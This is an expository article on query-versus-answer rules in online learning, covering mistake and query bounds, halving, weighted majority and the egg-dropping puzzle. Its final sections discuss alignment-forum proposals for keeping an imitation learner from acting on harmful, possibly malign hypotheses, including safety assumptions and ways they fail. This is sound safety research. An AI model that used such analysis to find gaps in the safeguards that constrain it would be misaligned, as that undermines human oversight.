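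The leading answer was correct in every one of those rounds, so a learner that always went with the majority would have made no mistakes. This is true of all the longest runs, because a query uses ln(1/p) of the budget, where p is the correct answer's share of the surviving mass. A query uses little of the budget when the majority is right and p is just below 0.95, but nearly as much as a mistake would when the correct answer has a share of slightly more than 5 per cent. Most queries in a long series therefore confirm what the learner already thought likely.

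The adversary cannot keep up this pace when the thresholds have equal weights. Once fewer than 20 of the 1,024 thresholds remain, each one holds more than 5 per cent of the posterior, and every query removes at least one of them. The adversary can therefore force only 87 queries, not 135.

The posterior threshold saves far more queries with the single-point functions. On each input, only one candidate predicts "positive", and it starts with about 0.1 per cent of the posterior. With 1,024 such functions and β = 0.05, the learner answers "negative" until only 19 candidates are left, then makes at most 18 queries, compared with 1,023 under unanimity. If the positive point comes up earlier, the learner makes one mistake, which identifies the function.

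### A threshold that changes during the run

With β fixed at 0.05, the learner makes at most two mistakes on 1,024 thresholds but may query 87 times. On the same class, the optimal algorithm of Zhang and Chaudhuri makes at most 18 queries and mistakes combined if it is allowed two mistakes, and at most 44 if it is allowed only one.

The rule that Sayedi and colleagues give for finite classes saves queries by letting the learner answer when only a few hypotheses disagree with the majority. Suppose the learner starts with 1,024 hypotheses and may make one mistake. It answers with the majority when fewer than √|H| = 32 hypotheses disagree, and queries otherwise. Each query before the mistake removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there are at most 32 such queries. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and the learner then answers only when they all agree, which requires fewer than 32 further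 queries. The total stays below 64, and Sayedi and colleagues reduce it to about 45 by adjusting the threshold after each example. For k permitted mistakes, their general limit is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k + 1)) queries.

Thirty-two dissenting hypotheses are 3 per cent of 1,024 but 25 per cent of 128. As the version space shrinks, this learner accepts a larger share of dissent, because a mistake would leave less work to do afterwards. A fixed β applies the same standard to every answer, however much work is left. That uniformity can matter more when the posterior shares are meant as probabilities.

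### Halving and weighted majority

If β is raised to 1/2 and the questions have yes-or-no answers, one answer always has at least half of the surviving mass, so the learner never queries. Each mistake removes at least half of the surviving mass, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With equal weights this is the halving algorithm, which is at the opposite end of this family of rules from unanimity. Littlestone and Warmuth trace it to 1972 work by Barzdin and Freivalds. It predicts with the majority of the hypotheses that have made no errors and is wrong at most log₂|H| times, or ten times for 1,024 hypotheses.

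Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, point out that halving keeps the same limit even if it discards hypotheses only after its own mistakes. The mass-threshold rule also keeps the same limit if the learner ignores what it could have learned from its correct answers.

One false answer can ruin halving, because it may eliminate the best hypothesis for good. Weighted majority voting, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced as a remedy, multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by a factor r between 0 and 1 where halving would remove it. The proof again follows the total weight. When the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the weight shrink by the factor r, so the total falls to at most (1 + r)/2 of what it was. A hypothesis with prior weight w that errs m times still has weight w·r^m. The vote therefore makes at most

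[ln(1/w) + m·ln(1/r)] / ln(2/(1 + r))

mistakes. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and r = 1/2, the limit is 24 if the best hypothesis is never wrong and 31 if it is wrong three times. Halving would make at most ten mistakes in the error-free case, so the tolerance for errors has a price.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues later reduced the worst-case number of mistakes for deterministic voting by replacing the powers of r with sums of binomial coefficients. A learner that chooses its answers partly at random can roughly halve the deterministic limit on average, according to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023).

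Littlestone and Warmuth also show that a prior can set mistake limits without expressing belief. Initial weights of 2^(−Mᵢ) ensure that the vote makes at most M₁ mistakes if the first function is true, M₂ if the second is, and so on, provided the weights add up to less than 2. If the inputs can produce every possible pattern of answers across the functions, no deterministic learner can meet a set of limits whose weights add up to 2 or more. With 1,024 functions, one can have a limit of zero mistakes while the others have a limit of ten, but a second cannot also have a limit of zero because those two weights alone would add up to 2. Under the mass-threshold rule, the prior similarly sets low query limits for heavy hypotheses and high limits for light ones.

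### A limit on mistakes and a probability of error

A threshold of β = 0.05 supports two different statements about reliability, and it is easy to take one for the other.

The budget limits the total number of mistakes in a run, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever inputs arrive. For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is two. The limit holds even if the prior is inaccurate, as long as the true hypothesis has weight w. Littlestone and Warmuth's worst-case bounds likewise require no probabilistic assumptions about inputs or answers.

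The posterior also gives a probability of error for each answer. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, and the choice of inputs reveals nothing about it beyond the answers already seen. Then, given everything the learner has observed, the probability that its answer is wrong equals the dissenters' posterior weight, which is at most 0.05 whenever the learner answers.

Neither statement implies the other. In the earlier example of four hypotheses, "yes" had a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong, because only h₄, with 2 per cent of the posterior, gave a different answer. If h₄ is true, "yes" is certainly wrong, and the limit on mistakes guarantees only that such errors can't go on for long. Suppose an adversary knows the truth and shows the disputed input only when h₄ is true. Every "yes" the learner gives to that input will then be wrong, even though the adversary drew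 the true hypothesis from the prior, but the limit on mistakes will still hold.

The budget allows two errors in a thousand answers, although an error probability of 5 per cent might suggest about fifty. The errors are not independent, because each one removes at least 95 per cent of the surviving mass and leaves the learner much better informed.

A truth drawn from the prior also lowers the number of queries on average. For yes-or-no questions, each query then has more than a 5 per cent chance of showing that the minority was right, which uses up a large part of the budget at once. The expected cost of a query is at least

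β·ln(1/β) + (1 − β)·ln(1/(1 − β)),

or about 0.199 at β = 0.05, nearly four times the minimum cost. Dividing 6.93 by this gives an average of at most 35 queries, compared with 135 in the worst case that the budget allows. The average applies only if the prior describes how the truth was chosen. For a fixed but unlucky truth, the worst-case figure is the relevant one.

### Averaged classifiers

Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, analyse a similar vote for data on which even the best hypothesis is sometimes wrong. Their learner receives a fixed set of m training examples, drawn independently from one source, and then classifies new examples from that source without learning any further. In their illustration, the best hypothesis in the class errs 1 per cent of the time, but the one that best fits the training data errs 5 per cent of the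 time. The aim is for a learner that can abstain to do so on about 4 per cent of new examples and be wrong on about 1 per cent.

Each hypothesis gets a weight of e^(−η × its training error rate), where η sets how strongly errors reduce the weight. For a new example, the learner divides the total weight behind one answer by the total weight behind the other, takes the logarithm and divides by η. If the result is within Δ of zero, it abstains, and otherwise it gives the answer with more weight. This is equivalent to a mass threshold, where the learner abstains when the lighter side holds at least 1/(1 + e^(ηΔ)) of the total weight. The bound on abstentions assumes that ηΔ is at most 1/2, so the learner abstains only on close votes, where the lighter side holds at least 38 per cent of the weight.

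Let ε be the error rate of the best hypothesis. Freund and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the probability of a wrong answer is at most about 2ε plus a term that shrinks as m grows and does not depend on the number of hypotheses. The probability of abstaining is at most about 5ε plus a term that grows with ln|H|. A larger class therefore raises the bound on abstentions but not the bound on errors. For infinite classes, the inverse of the total prior weight of the hypotheses with error at most ε replaces |H|. Similarly, the total weight of the hypotheses that fit the run could replace w above.

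The factor of 2 is unavoidable for this kind of vote. Suppose all the hypotheses are right except on a region containing a fraction 2ε of the examples, and slightly more than half of them are wrong on each example in that region. Each hypothesis errs on about half of the region, so its error rate is near ε, but the majority is wrong on nearly all of the region, so its error rate is near 2ε.

These are rates per example, so if ε is 1 per cent, the limit on abstentions stays near 5 per cent however many new examples arrive. The noise-free online learner, by contrast, eventually stops asking. Freund and colleagues do not assume that the truth was drawn from the prior, so their result is closer to the worst-case limit on mistakes than to a calibrated probability.

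They also warn against reading the vote as the probability that an answer is correct, because a rule can dominate the vote by being better than the others even if it still makes mistakes. Their example is a class of 100 rules, one with an error rate of 10 per cent and the rest above 20 per cent. After a few hundred training examples, the best rule is likely to outweigh all the others combined. The learner then always follows that rule and never abstains, but gets one answer in ten wrong.

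## What changes when no mistake is allowed

The mass-threshold rule saves queries by letting the learner answer while a few hypotheses still disagree, and sometimes the true hypothesis is one of those few. A learner that must never be wrong has to set β below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which raises the bound on queries to about (1/w)·ln(1/w). If w is one in a thousand, the bound is 134 queries at β = 0.05 but nearly 7,000 once β is low enough to exclude mistakes. Most of the gap between the logarithmic count and the linear one therefore comes from forbidding mistakes, and in some classes allowing a single mistake removes nearly all of it.

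### A threshold below the weight of the truth

With error-free feedback, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below w. The learner answers only when the hypotheses that disagree with its answer have a total posterior weight of at most β. If β is smaller than w, the true hypothesis can't be among them, so every answer is correct. The learner still makes at most (1/β)·ln(1/w) queries, which is about (1/w)·ln(1/w) when β is just below w.

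Some classes need that many queries. Let w be 0.1 and β be 0.09, and suppose that each of 24 wrong hypotheses disagrees with all the other hypotheses on one input, a different input for each. The first holds about 9.15 per cent of the prior, and each later one holds 9.15 per cent of what the earlier ones leave, so the true hypothesis gets the last 10 per cent. If the inputs arrive in the same order, the earlier wrong hypotheses have been ruled out by the time each new one disagrees, so it holds about 9.15 per cent of the posterior. That exceeds β and triggers a query each time, for a total of 24.

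Choosing this β safely requires a lower bound δ on w, and a learner with that bound can do better. Since the prior weights sum to one, at most 1/δ hypotheses can weigh δ or more, and the true hypothesis is one of them. The learner can therefore discard every lighter hypothesis before the first round, as one commenter proposes in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If it then applies the unanimity rule to the rest, it makes no mistakes and at most 1/δ − 1 queries. This limit is nine for δ = 0.1 and 999 for δ = 0.001. In the example above, a learner with δ = 0.1 never queries, because all 24 wrong hypotheses weigh less than 0.1.

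If N hypotheses have equal weights, the two methods coincide when β is below 1/N. A single hypothesis that disagrees with the rest always has at least 1/N of the posterior, so the learner queries at any disagreement.

Removing the logarithmic factor helps little when w is tiny. For the earlier 100-bit model, 1/δ is about 10³⁰, compared with a limit of 1,351 queries at β = 0.05.

### One decision on which the truth is alone

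An example in the same forum discussion shows that no rule can combine the logarithmic count with the guarantee for every class of hypotheses. In the example, a learner faces N decisions and has N hypotheses about a person whose behaviour is deterministic. On one of the decisions, though the learner doesn't know which, all N − 1 wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a different wrong hypothesis disagrees with the true one, and the remaining N − 2 wrong hypotheses agree with it.

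With four hypotheses, the decisions could look like this:

| Decision | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ (true) | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | go | go | go |
| 2 | go | stop | go | go |
| 3 | go | go | stop | go |
| 4 | go | go | go | stop |

The hypotheses are again the single-point functions, with "stop" in place of "positive". "Go" is correct on decisions 1, 2 and 4 and catastrophic on decision 3. Without the label on h₃, the table would not show which decision is dangerous, because each hypothesis disagrees with all the others on exactly one decision.

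Let N be 1,000, with equal weights and β = 0.05. Each lone hypothesis starts with 0.1 per cent of the posterior, so the learner sides with the majority until only 19 hypotheses remain, and then begins to query. If the dangerous decision is equally likely to come at any point, it has a 98.1 per cent chance of falling among the first 981 decisions, in which case the learner takes the catastrophic action. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces that chance only to 90.1 per cent, and for any fixed β it approaches 100 per cent as N grows. The joint budget for queries and mistakes still holds, since the learner errs only once, but here even one mistake is not allowed.

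No other rule can avoid both the mistake and the queries. As with any single-point class, a learner that must always be right has to ask at each decision, and each "go" answer rules out only one hypothesis. If the dangerous decision comes last, the learner makes N − 1 queries and can then answer the last one without asking.

If the dangerous decision comes earlier, at position k, the learner stops after k queries, since the answer "stop" refutes every wrong hypothesis at once. When all N positions are equally likely, the average is

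[1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) + (N − 1)] / N = (N − 1)(N + 2) / (2N).

For N = 1,000 this is about 500 queries.

Accepting a small risk barely reduces the number of queries. A learner that tolerates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and sees the correct answer after every round can follow the majority on the first ten decisions, which lowers its average from about 500 queries to about 491. If it tolerates a 50 per cent chance, it still makes about 125 queries on average.

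The commenter who posed the example reasoned that all the decisions and hypotheses are symmetrical, so the learner must query on all N decisions, and the number of queries grows as 1/w. Michael Cohen, of the 2021 imitation paper, replied that they are "not quite symmetrical", because by the middle of the run some wrong hypotheses have already made a false prediction. He still agreed with the conclusion, and added that the bound he had proved was worse than 1/w. The asymmetry he pointed out removes only the last query. The dangerous decision itself accounts for the larger reduction, from N queries to about N/2 on average.

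Cohen also used the example to compare two ways of predicting without queries. A learner that follows the majority errs once, while one that always follows the single heaviest hypothesis can err N − 1 times if ties break badly. It follows h₁ on decision 1, h₂ on decision 2 and so on, and each hypothesis is wrong on the decision where the learner follows it. The logarithmic limit on mistakes therefore depends on a vote across the whole posterior.

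Cohen and the commenter disagreed about how often real data would look like this. Cohen called the situation "pretty preposterous". He argued that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, it would refute at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth, and that the count would stay logarithmic as long as this continued. The commenter answered that this phase must end if the class contains any hypothesis that is correct for a long time and then errs once at a chosen moment. The commenter added that a theorem would need an explicit assumption about what happens afterwards.

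A small calculation supports the commenter's caution. If a learner starts with 1,048,576 hypotheses and each of the first ten queries removes half of those that remain, 1,024 are left. If one hypothesis at a time then disagrees with the rest and is removed, the learner can need 1,023 more queries. The first ten queries remove 99.9 per cent of the hypotheses but are about 1 per cent of all the queries.

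### How much a few mistakes save

On the single-point functions, allowing one mistake reduces the worst case from N − 1 queries to none. For other finite classes with yes-or-no answers, the limit from Sayedi and colleagues given earlier is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k + 1)) queries with k permitted mistakes. When |H| is 1,024, this limit falls from 64 queries with one permitted mistake to 20 with four.

Their learner sets a limit on the number of dissenters it will overrule, and recalculates it after every mistake. If P is the current version space and j mistakes remain, the limit is |P|^(j/(j + 1)). The learner answers with the majority when fewer hypotheses than this dissent, and otherwise queries. With 1,024 hypotheses and four mistakes, the run has at most five stages:

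| Mistakes remaining | Hypotheses at the start of the stage | Answers if the dissenters number | Queries in the stage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | fewer than 256 | 4 |
| 3 | fewer than 256 | fewer than 64 | 4 |
| 2 | fewer than 64 | fewer than 16 | 4 |
| 1 | fewer than 16 | fewer than 4 | 4 |
| 0 | fewer than 4 | none | 4 |

The last three columns give the limits for the largest version space that can enter each stage. The reasoning is the same as for one mistake. In the first stage, each query removes at least 256 hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than 256.

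The exponent comes from having every stage shrink the version space by the same factor. If the stages shrink it by factors r₀, r₁, …, r_k, the product of the factors is |H| and the total number of queries is at most their sum. For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when the factors are equal, so each is |H|^(1/(k + 1)).

The formula is useful only when k is small. For 1,024 hypotheses, it falls to about 19 at six mistakes and then rises, even though a learner allowed ten mistakes needs no queries because it can follow the majority.

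### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a well-known puzzle. A player has two identical eggs and a building with n floors, and must find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. An egg that survives a drop is undamaged and can be dropped again. The player wants to guarantee an answer in as few drops as possible.

With one egg, the player has to start at the first floor and go up one at a time, since a break would end the search. A learner with no mistakes left is in the same position. A second egg allows the player to skip floors. In a building of 36 floors, the player then needs at most eight drops, starting with the first egg from floor 8. If it breaks, the player tries the second egg from floors 1 to 7 in order, which takes at most seven more drops. If it survives, seven drops are left, so the next jump can be only seven floors, to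 floor 15. Each later jump is one floor shorter than the last, so the remaining drops are from floors 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36.

A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and k permitted mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs. The skipped floors correspond to the dissenters that the learner overrules, because these are what remain to be searched after a break or a mistake. The shrinking jumps show why a constant limit on dissenters wastes queries, and why adjusting the limit after every example lowers the number of queries from 64 to about 45 when one mistake is allowed.

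The two games have nearly the same worst-case length, even though the egg player chooses the floors and an adversary chooses the learner's inputs. A building with 1,023 floors has 1,024 possible answers, and a player with two eggs needs at most 45 drops to find the right one. With 1,024 thresholds and one permitted mistake, the adversary can make the learner's game last 44 rounds but no longer.

### The optimal count for each class

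Zhang and Chaudhuri obtain that exact figure from the extended Littlestone dimension. The dimension counts queries and mistakes together. Write D(V, k) for its value when V is the version space and the learner may make k mistakes. D(V, 0) is the unanimity count Q(V) defined earlier, and D(V, k) is 0 if V has one member. Otherwise, for a finite class and k of at least 1,

D(V, k) = 1 + max over x, max over y, of min{ D(V after y, k − 1), D(V after the opposite of y, k) }.

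The adversary chooses an input x on which the members of V disagree, and an answer y. The learner then has two options, and the minimum is taken over them. If it answers the opposite of y, the adversary reveals y and the learner uses up one of its allowed mistakes. If it queries, the adversary reveals the opposite of y. Answering y is no better than querying, because the adversary would still reveal the opposite of y and the learner would have one fewer mistake left.

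Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm follows the same comparison. On a disputed input with at least one mistake left, it works out three numbers:

1. the rounds still to come if it answers "positive" and is wrong;
2. the rounds still to come if it answers "negative" and is wrong;
3. the rounds still to come if it queries and receives the less helpful answer.

It takes the action with the smallest number, and once it has used up its mistakes, it queries on every disputed input.

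A learner with 1,024 candidate thresholds and one permitted mistake should answer if 30 thresholds disagree with the majority. If it answers with the majority and is wrong, it has 30 candidates and no permitted mistakes left, which means up to 29 more queries. If it queries and the majority is right, it has 994 candidates and one permitted mistake left, which can take 44 more rounds. If 100 thresholds disagree, the learner should query, because a wrong answer could lead to 99 more queries, while a query leaves at most 42 more rounds. The two options are equally good when 44 thresholds disagree, or about 4 per cent of the class. With 100 thresholds left, they are equally good when 13 disagree, or 13 per cent.

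For n thresholds, the dimension is the largest t that satisfies

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ n,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the same formula is an upper limit for every class of n hypotheses with yes-or-no answers. Thresholds are therefore a worst case among classes of their size, however many mistakes the learner may make.

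The mass-threshold rule can also respect a limit on mistakes. After k + 1 mistakes, at most β^(k + 1) of the prior mass would survive, so a β just below w^(1/(k + 1)) allows no more than k. The following table compares the results for 1,024 equally weighted thresholds:

| Mistakes permitted | Queries that an adversary can force from the mass-threshold rule | Limit on queries from Sayedi and colleagues | Optimal total of queries and mistakes |
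|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 127 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 49 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 | 11 |

Most of the gap between the mass-threshold rule and the optimal learner arises late in the run. With one permitted mistake, β is just below 1/32, so once 31 thresholds remain, a single dissenter triggers a query and the learner can make up to 30 more. The optimal learner would use the mistake, which is still available at that point, and finish from the same position in at most seven rounds.

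Classes of the same size can gain very different amounts from the same permission. In this table, each entry counts queries and mistakes together:

| Class | No mistakes | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 single-point functions | 1,023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 thresholds | 1,023 | 44 | 18 | 11 |
| Parity functions on 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| At most three exceptional points in an infinite set | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 3 |

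For parity functions, forbidding mistakes does not increase the total number of mistakes and queries, because every disputed input splits the version space into equally difficult halves. The learner gets exactly as much information from a mistake as from a query, so each permitted mistake replaces one query.

The last row comes from Zhang and Chaudhuri's analysis of functions that give the same answer everywhere except at l points or fewer. A learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may need an unlimited number of queries, while a learner allowed l mistakes needs none. Allowing mistakes is therefore worthwhile for this class only if the allowance covers every exception and the mistakes do little harm.

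### Rules that a computer can run

Both general methods must track every surviving hypothesis, and Zhang and Chaudhuri's must also compute the dimension of many subsets of the class. This takes too long for large classes, so researchers have looked for faster methods for particular cases.

Sayedi and colleagues give a simple one for monotone disjunctions, rules that return "positive" when at least one variable on some list is true. Like conjunctions, these can force a unanimity learner to make more than a million queries with forty variables, because a "positive" answer on an input with many undecided variables shows only that at least one of them is on the list.

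The learner avoids such queries by guessing. It records which variables it knows to be on the list, which it knows to be off it, and which are undecided. When the known variables don't settle the answer, it counts the undecided ones that are true. If there is only one, the learner queries, and the answer decides that variable. If there are two or more, it answers "positive". Should that be wrong, none of them is on the list, so the mistake decides at least two variables. With n variables, Q queries and M mistakes,

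Q + 2M ≤ n.

With 40 variables, the learner therefore makes at most 40 queries, or 20 mistakes, or a mixture such as 20 queries and 10 mistakes. If a query carries a smaller penalty than a mistake, this learner has a lower worst-case total penalty than the best learner that never abstains, which can make n mistakes.

If twenty mistakes are still too many, a variant that also remembers pairs of variables, at least one of which must be on the list, lowers the limit to a third of n. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) report in *Learning Disjunctions* that the only earlier polynomial-time method that kept mistakes to a smaller fraction ε of n had a query bound on the order of n^(1/ε). With forty variables and ten mistakes, that is 40⁴, or about 2.6 million queries. Their algorithm comes close to the optimal trade-off between mistakes and queries.

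For linear separators, Sayedi and colleagues estimate the posterior shares instead of computing them exactly. The learner draws separators at random from those that fit the data and counts how many would label the new point "positive". In the earlier case of ten coordinates and a margin of 0.1, a learner that always follows the majority can make about 50 mistakes. To keep the number to ten, Sayedi and colleagues set β to about 1/33, which would allow about 1,100 queries if the shares were exact. Over a thousand rounds, the learner would draw about 3,600 random separators for each decision. Because of estimation error, a query may remove as little as an eighth of the intended share, which raises the limit to about 9,100 queries.

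### When most inputs are random

Many of the extra abstentions needed so far to avoid every mistake come from inputs arriving in an unfavourable order. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) considers a milder case, in which some inputs are independent random draws from one fixed source and an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner can't tell which inputs were inserted, but the feedback is always correct. Every mistake counts against the learner, while an abstention counts only if the input came from the source.

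Even here, a learner that doesn't know the source can't keep both mistakes and abstentions low. Yu and Blanchard prove that for some class with VC dimension 1, the same as thresholds, and for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any learner to make, in expectation over T rounds, at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1 − α)/2 counted abstentions. Over a million rounds, a learner with fewer than 0.98 expected mistakes may have to abstain on more than 15,800 ordinary inputs on average. A learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes, which includes any learner that is never wrong, may have to abstain on 500,000.

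Their algorithm works for every class of finite VC dimension d if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. When they balance the two kinds of error, both grow roughly as T^(3/4). *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves this to about T^α mistakes and d·T^(1 − α) abstentions, and shows that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. If d = 1 and the two kinds of error are balanced, the new learner makes about a thousand errors of each kind in a million rounds, ignoring constants, compared with more than thirty thousand for the earlier algorithm.

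Knowing the source changes the result far more than a better algorithm does. When the source is known, Blanchard and colleagues' learner makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two counted abstentions over a million rounds with d = 1, even against an adversary that adapts to its behaviour.

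## Bounds that depend on how much prior weight harmful hypotheses hold

A learner that must never be wrong has to query whenever its hypotheses disagree, even when a wrong answer would do no damage. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a less demanding rule in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Her learner tolerates harmless mistakes and queries when harmful hypotheses might be determining the answer. It makes at most about log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ queries, where ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of the harmful hypotheses and δ is a lower bound on w, the prior weight of the true one. If ε is much larger than δ, the second term dominates. The participants in the discussion disagreed about how large ε/δ would be for realistic models of a person.

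### The rule

Kosoy's sketch covers two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one of them with certainty. Before the first round, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. In each round, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, which gives p₀, and of those that predict 1, which gives p₁. It then acts as follows:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it takes action 0.
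- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it takes action 1.
- Otherwise it queries, and drops the hypotheses that predicted the wrong action.

The learner doesn't rescale the weights after a query, so p₀ + p₁ shrinks during the run while the required lead stays at ε. Suppose ε is 0.04. If p₀ is 0.30 and p₁ is 0.25, action 0 leads by 0.05 and the learner takes it. If p₀ is 0.06 and p₁ is 0.03, action 0 has two-thirds of the surviving weight but leads by only 0.03, so the learner queries.

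This amounts to a mass-threshold rule in which β changes. If the surviving weight is P and P is greater than ε, the learner answers when the dissenters hold less than (1 − ε/P)/2 of it. For small ε, the limits are:

| Surviving weight | Dissenters must hold less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 50 per cent |
| 4ε | 37.5 per cent |
| 2ε | 25 per cent |
| 1.1ε | 4.5 per cent |
| ε or less | any dissent triggers a query |

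The learner therefore begins close to the halving algorithm and ends by requiring unanimity. Sayedi and colleagues' learner does the opposite, accepting a larger share of dissent as the version space shrinks. Kosoy's learner has to become stricter because harmful hypotheses may survive while others are ruled out. Harmful hypotheses hold at most a fraction ε of the prior weight, but they could make up nearly all of what remains once the total has fallen to ε.

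### The safety assumptions

Kosoy makes four assumptions about safety:

1. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the learner knows δ.
2. The harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the learner knows ε.
3. A predictor that uses only harmless hypotheses is safe, whichever of them it uses.
4. If some way of behaving is safe, it remains safe when the learner queries in place of some of its predictions.

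She concedes that δ and ε are hard to determine but expects any scheme of this kind to need something like them. She would like a formal justification for the third assumption and says the fourth "can and should be questioned".

If ε is smaller than δ, every harmful hypothesis has weight below δ, so the first step removes them all. The learner could then follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses without querying. The rule is needed only when at least one harmful hypothesis might have weight δ or more.

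### What the learner's answer guarantees

Suppose the learner takes action 0 because p₀ > p₁ + ε. Let m₀ and m₁ be the parts of p₀ and p₁ that belong to harmful hypotheses. Together they come to at most ε, so among the harmless hypotheses the lead of action 0 is

(p₀ − m₀) − (p₁ − m₁) > ε − m₀ + m₁ ≥ 2m₁ ≥ 0.

Action 0 would therefore still win if the learner could identify and remove the harmful hypotheses. Michael Cohen gave this step in his reply to Kosoy, where he observed that harmful hypotheses can shift the outcome by at most ε. If the learner answers because the other answer has no support, all surviving hypotheses agree, including the true one, so the answer is correct.

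In the first case the answer may be wrong. If the totals are 0.30 and 0.25, the true hypothesis may be among those that total 0.25, and nearly half of the harmless hypotheses may agree with it. The learner is guaranteed only to do what a majority of the harmless hypotheses, by weight, would do.

If the learner sees the correct action after every round, it makes at most log₂(1/ε) such mistakes, or 20 for ε = 2⁻²⁰, because each mistake removes more than half of the surviving weight and none can happen once that weight is down to ε. Without that feedback, the learner can repeat a mistake indefinitely, so the third assumption has to cover every repetition.

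### Counting the queries

When the learner queries, p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so the larger of them is at most (P + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side and leaves the other. Writing P′ for the weight that remains,

P′ − ε ≤ (P − ε)/2.

The weight in excess of ε therefore at least halves with each query. The learner starts with a total of at most 1, so after log₂(1/ε) queries less than 2ε remains. From then on, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so fewer than 2ε/δ further queries can follow. The total is at most about

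log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ.

For ε = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 2⁻³⁰, this is 20 + 2,048 = 2,068 queries. A learner that discarded the same light hypotheses and then required unanimity could need about 10⁹.

Kosoy states the bound without constants, and a slightly longer calculation roughly halves this figure. The surviving weight's excess over ε keeps halving after the first 20 queries, so the weight is below ε + δ after log₂(1/δ) queries. At most ε/δ more queries can follow, so the total is at most log₂(1/δ) + ε/δ, or 1,054 in the example.

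Some classes come close to this limit. Suppose there are 2³⁰ hypotheses of equal prior weight, and each of the first 20 queries eliminates half of those that remain. The remaining 1,024 hypotheses have a total prior weight of exactly ε. If they behave like the single-point functions, the learner may need another 1,023 queries, for a total of 1,043.

In the following table, the last two columns give upper limits, using the tighter formula for Kosoy's rule:

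| ε | δ | ε/δ | Queries under Kosoy's rule | Queries under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁹ | 2⁻³⁰ | 2 | 32 | about 10⁹ |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 1,024 | 1,054 | about 10⁹ |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 10⁹ |
| 2⁻⁹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,024 | 1,124 | about 10³⁰ |

A much smaller δ adds only 70 queries if ε shrinks with it, as the second and last rows show. If ε stays the same, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/δ.

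The proof uses only what the learner finds out from queries, so the limit on queries holds even if the learner gets no feedback on its own answers.

### Harmless answers that do harm together

The guarantee applies to one answer at a time, but the third assumption covers everything the learner does. Kosoy herself called an earlier version of that assumption "cheating", because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

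Suppose three medicines, A, B and C, are safe in pairs but dangerous together. The learner has three equally weighted hypotheses about which medicines a pharmacist gives: A and B, A and C, or B and C. All three hypotheses are harmless. But each medicine has the support of two of them, so giving it leads withholding it by a third of the total weight. If ε is less than 1/3 and the learner gets no feedback on its own answers, it gives all three medicines without asking.

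Feedback after every round does not always prevent this. If the pharmacist would have given B and C, the learner gives A by mistake, and the feedback leaves it with only the true hypothesis. It then correctly gives B and C, which completes the dangerous combination.

A real pharmacist would check what the patient had already taken, and a good hypothesis about the pharmacist would include that check. The example works because these hypotheses ignore earlier medicines. More generally, a hypothesis can be harmless in every situation the person would bring about but harmful in one that the learner's mistakes have created. The third assumption excludes such cases, but the proof does not establish that assumption.

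Kosoy suggests assuming instead that every dangerous strategy has high Kolmogorov complexity relative to the demonstrator. This means that the shortest program that produces such a strategy would be long, even on a computer that could call on the demonstrator's own policy. She adds that a realistic version would also limit the computing resources. She did not derive a query bound from this assumption.

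She raises two other problems that a weighted vote does not address. First, an action may have different effects when an AI system takes it than when the person does, and an attacker might exploit the difference. Second, evaluating a hypothesis might cause harm through the computation's physical side effects, regardless of what the hypothesis predicts. The best remedy she knows for the second problem is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

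The fourth assumption can fail when waiting is dangerous. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who posed the earlier example in which the true hypothesis disagrees with all the others, asked whether all the systems using such a rule might stop at once. If they share the same hypotheses, one dissenting hypothesis could make every copy query at the same time, and no person could answer them all. Kosoy replied that the method should first be used for a single AI project to work out how to organise the world, not to control trillions of robots. That would reduce simultaneous queries, but the project would still have to be able to wait safely.

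### How large the ratio could be

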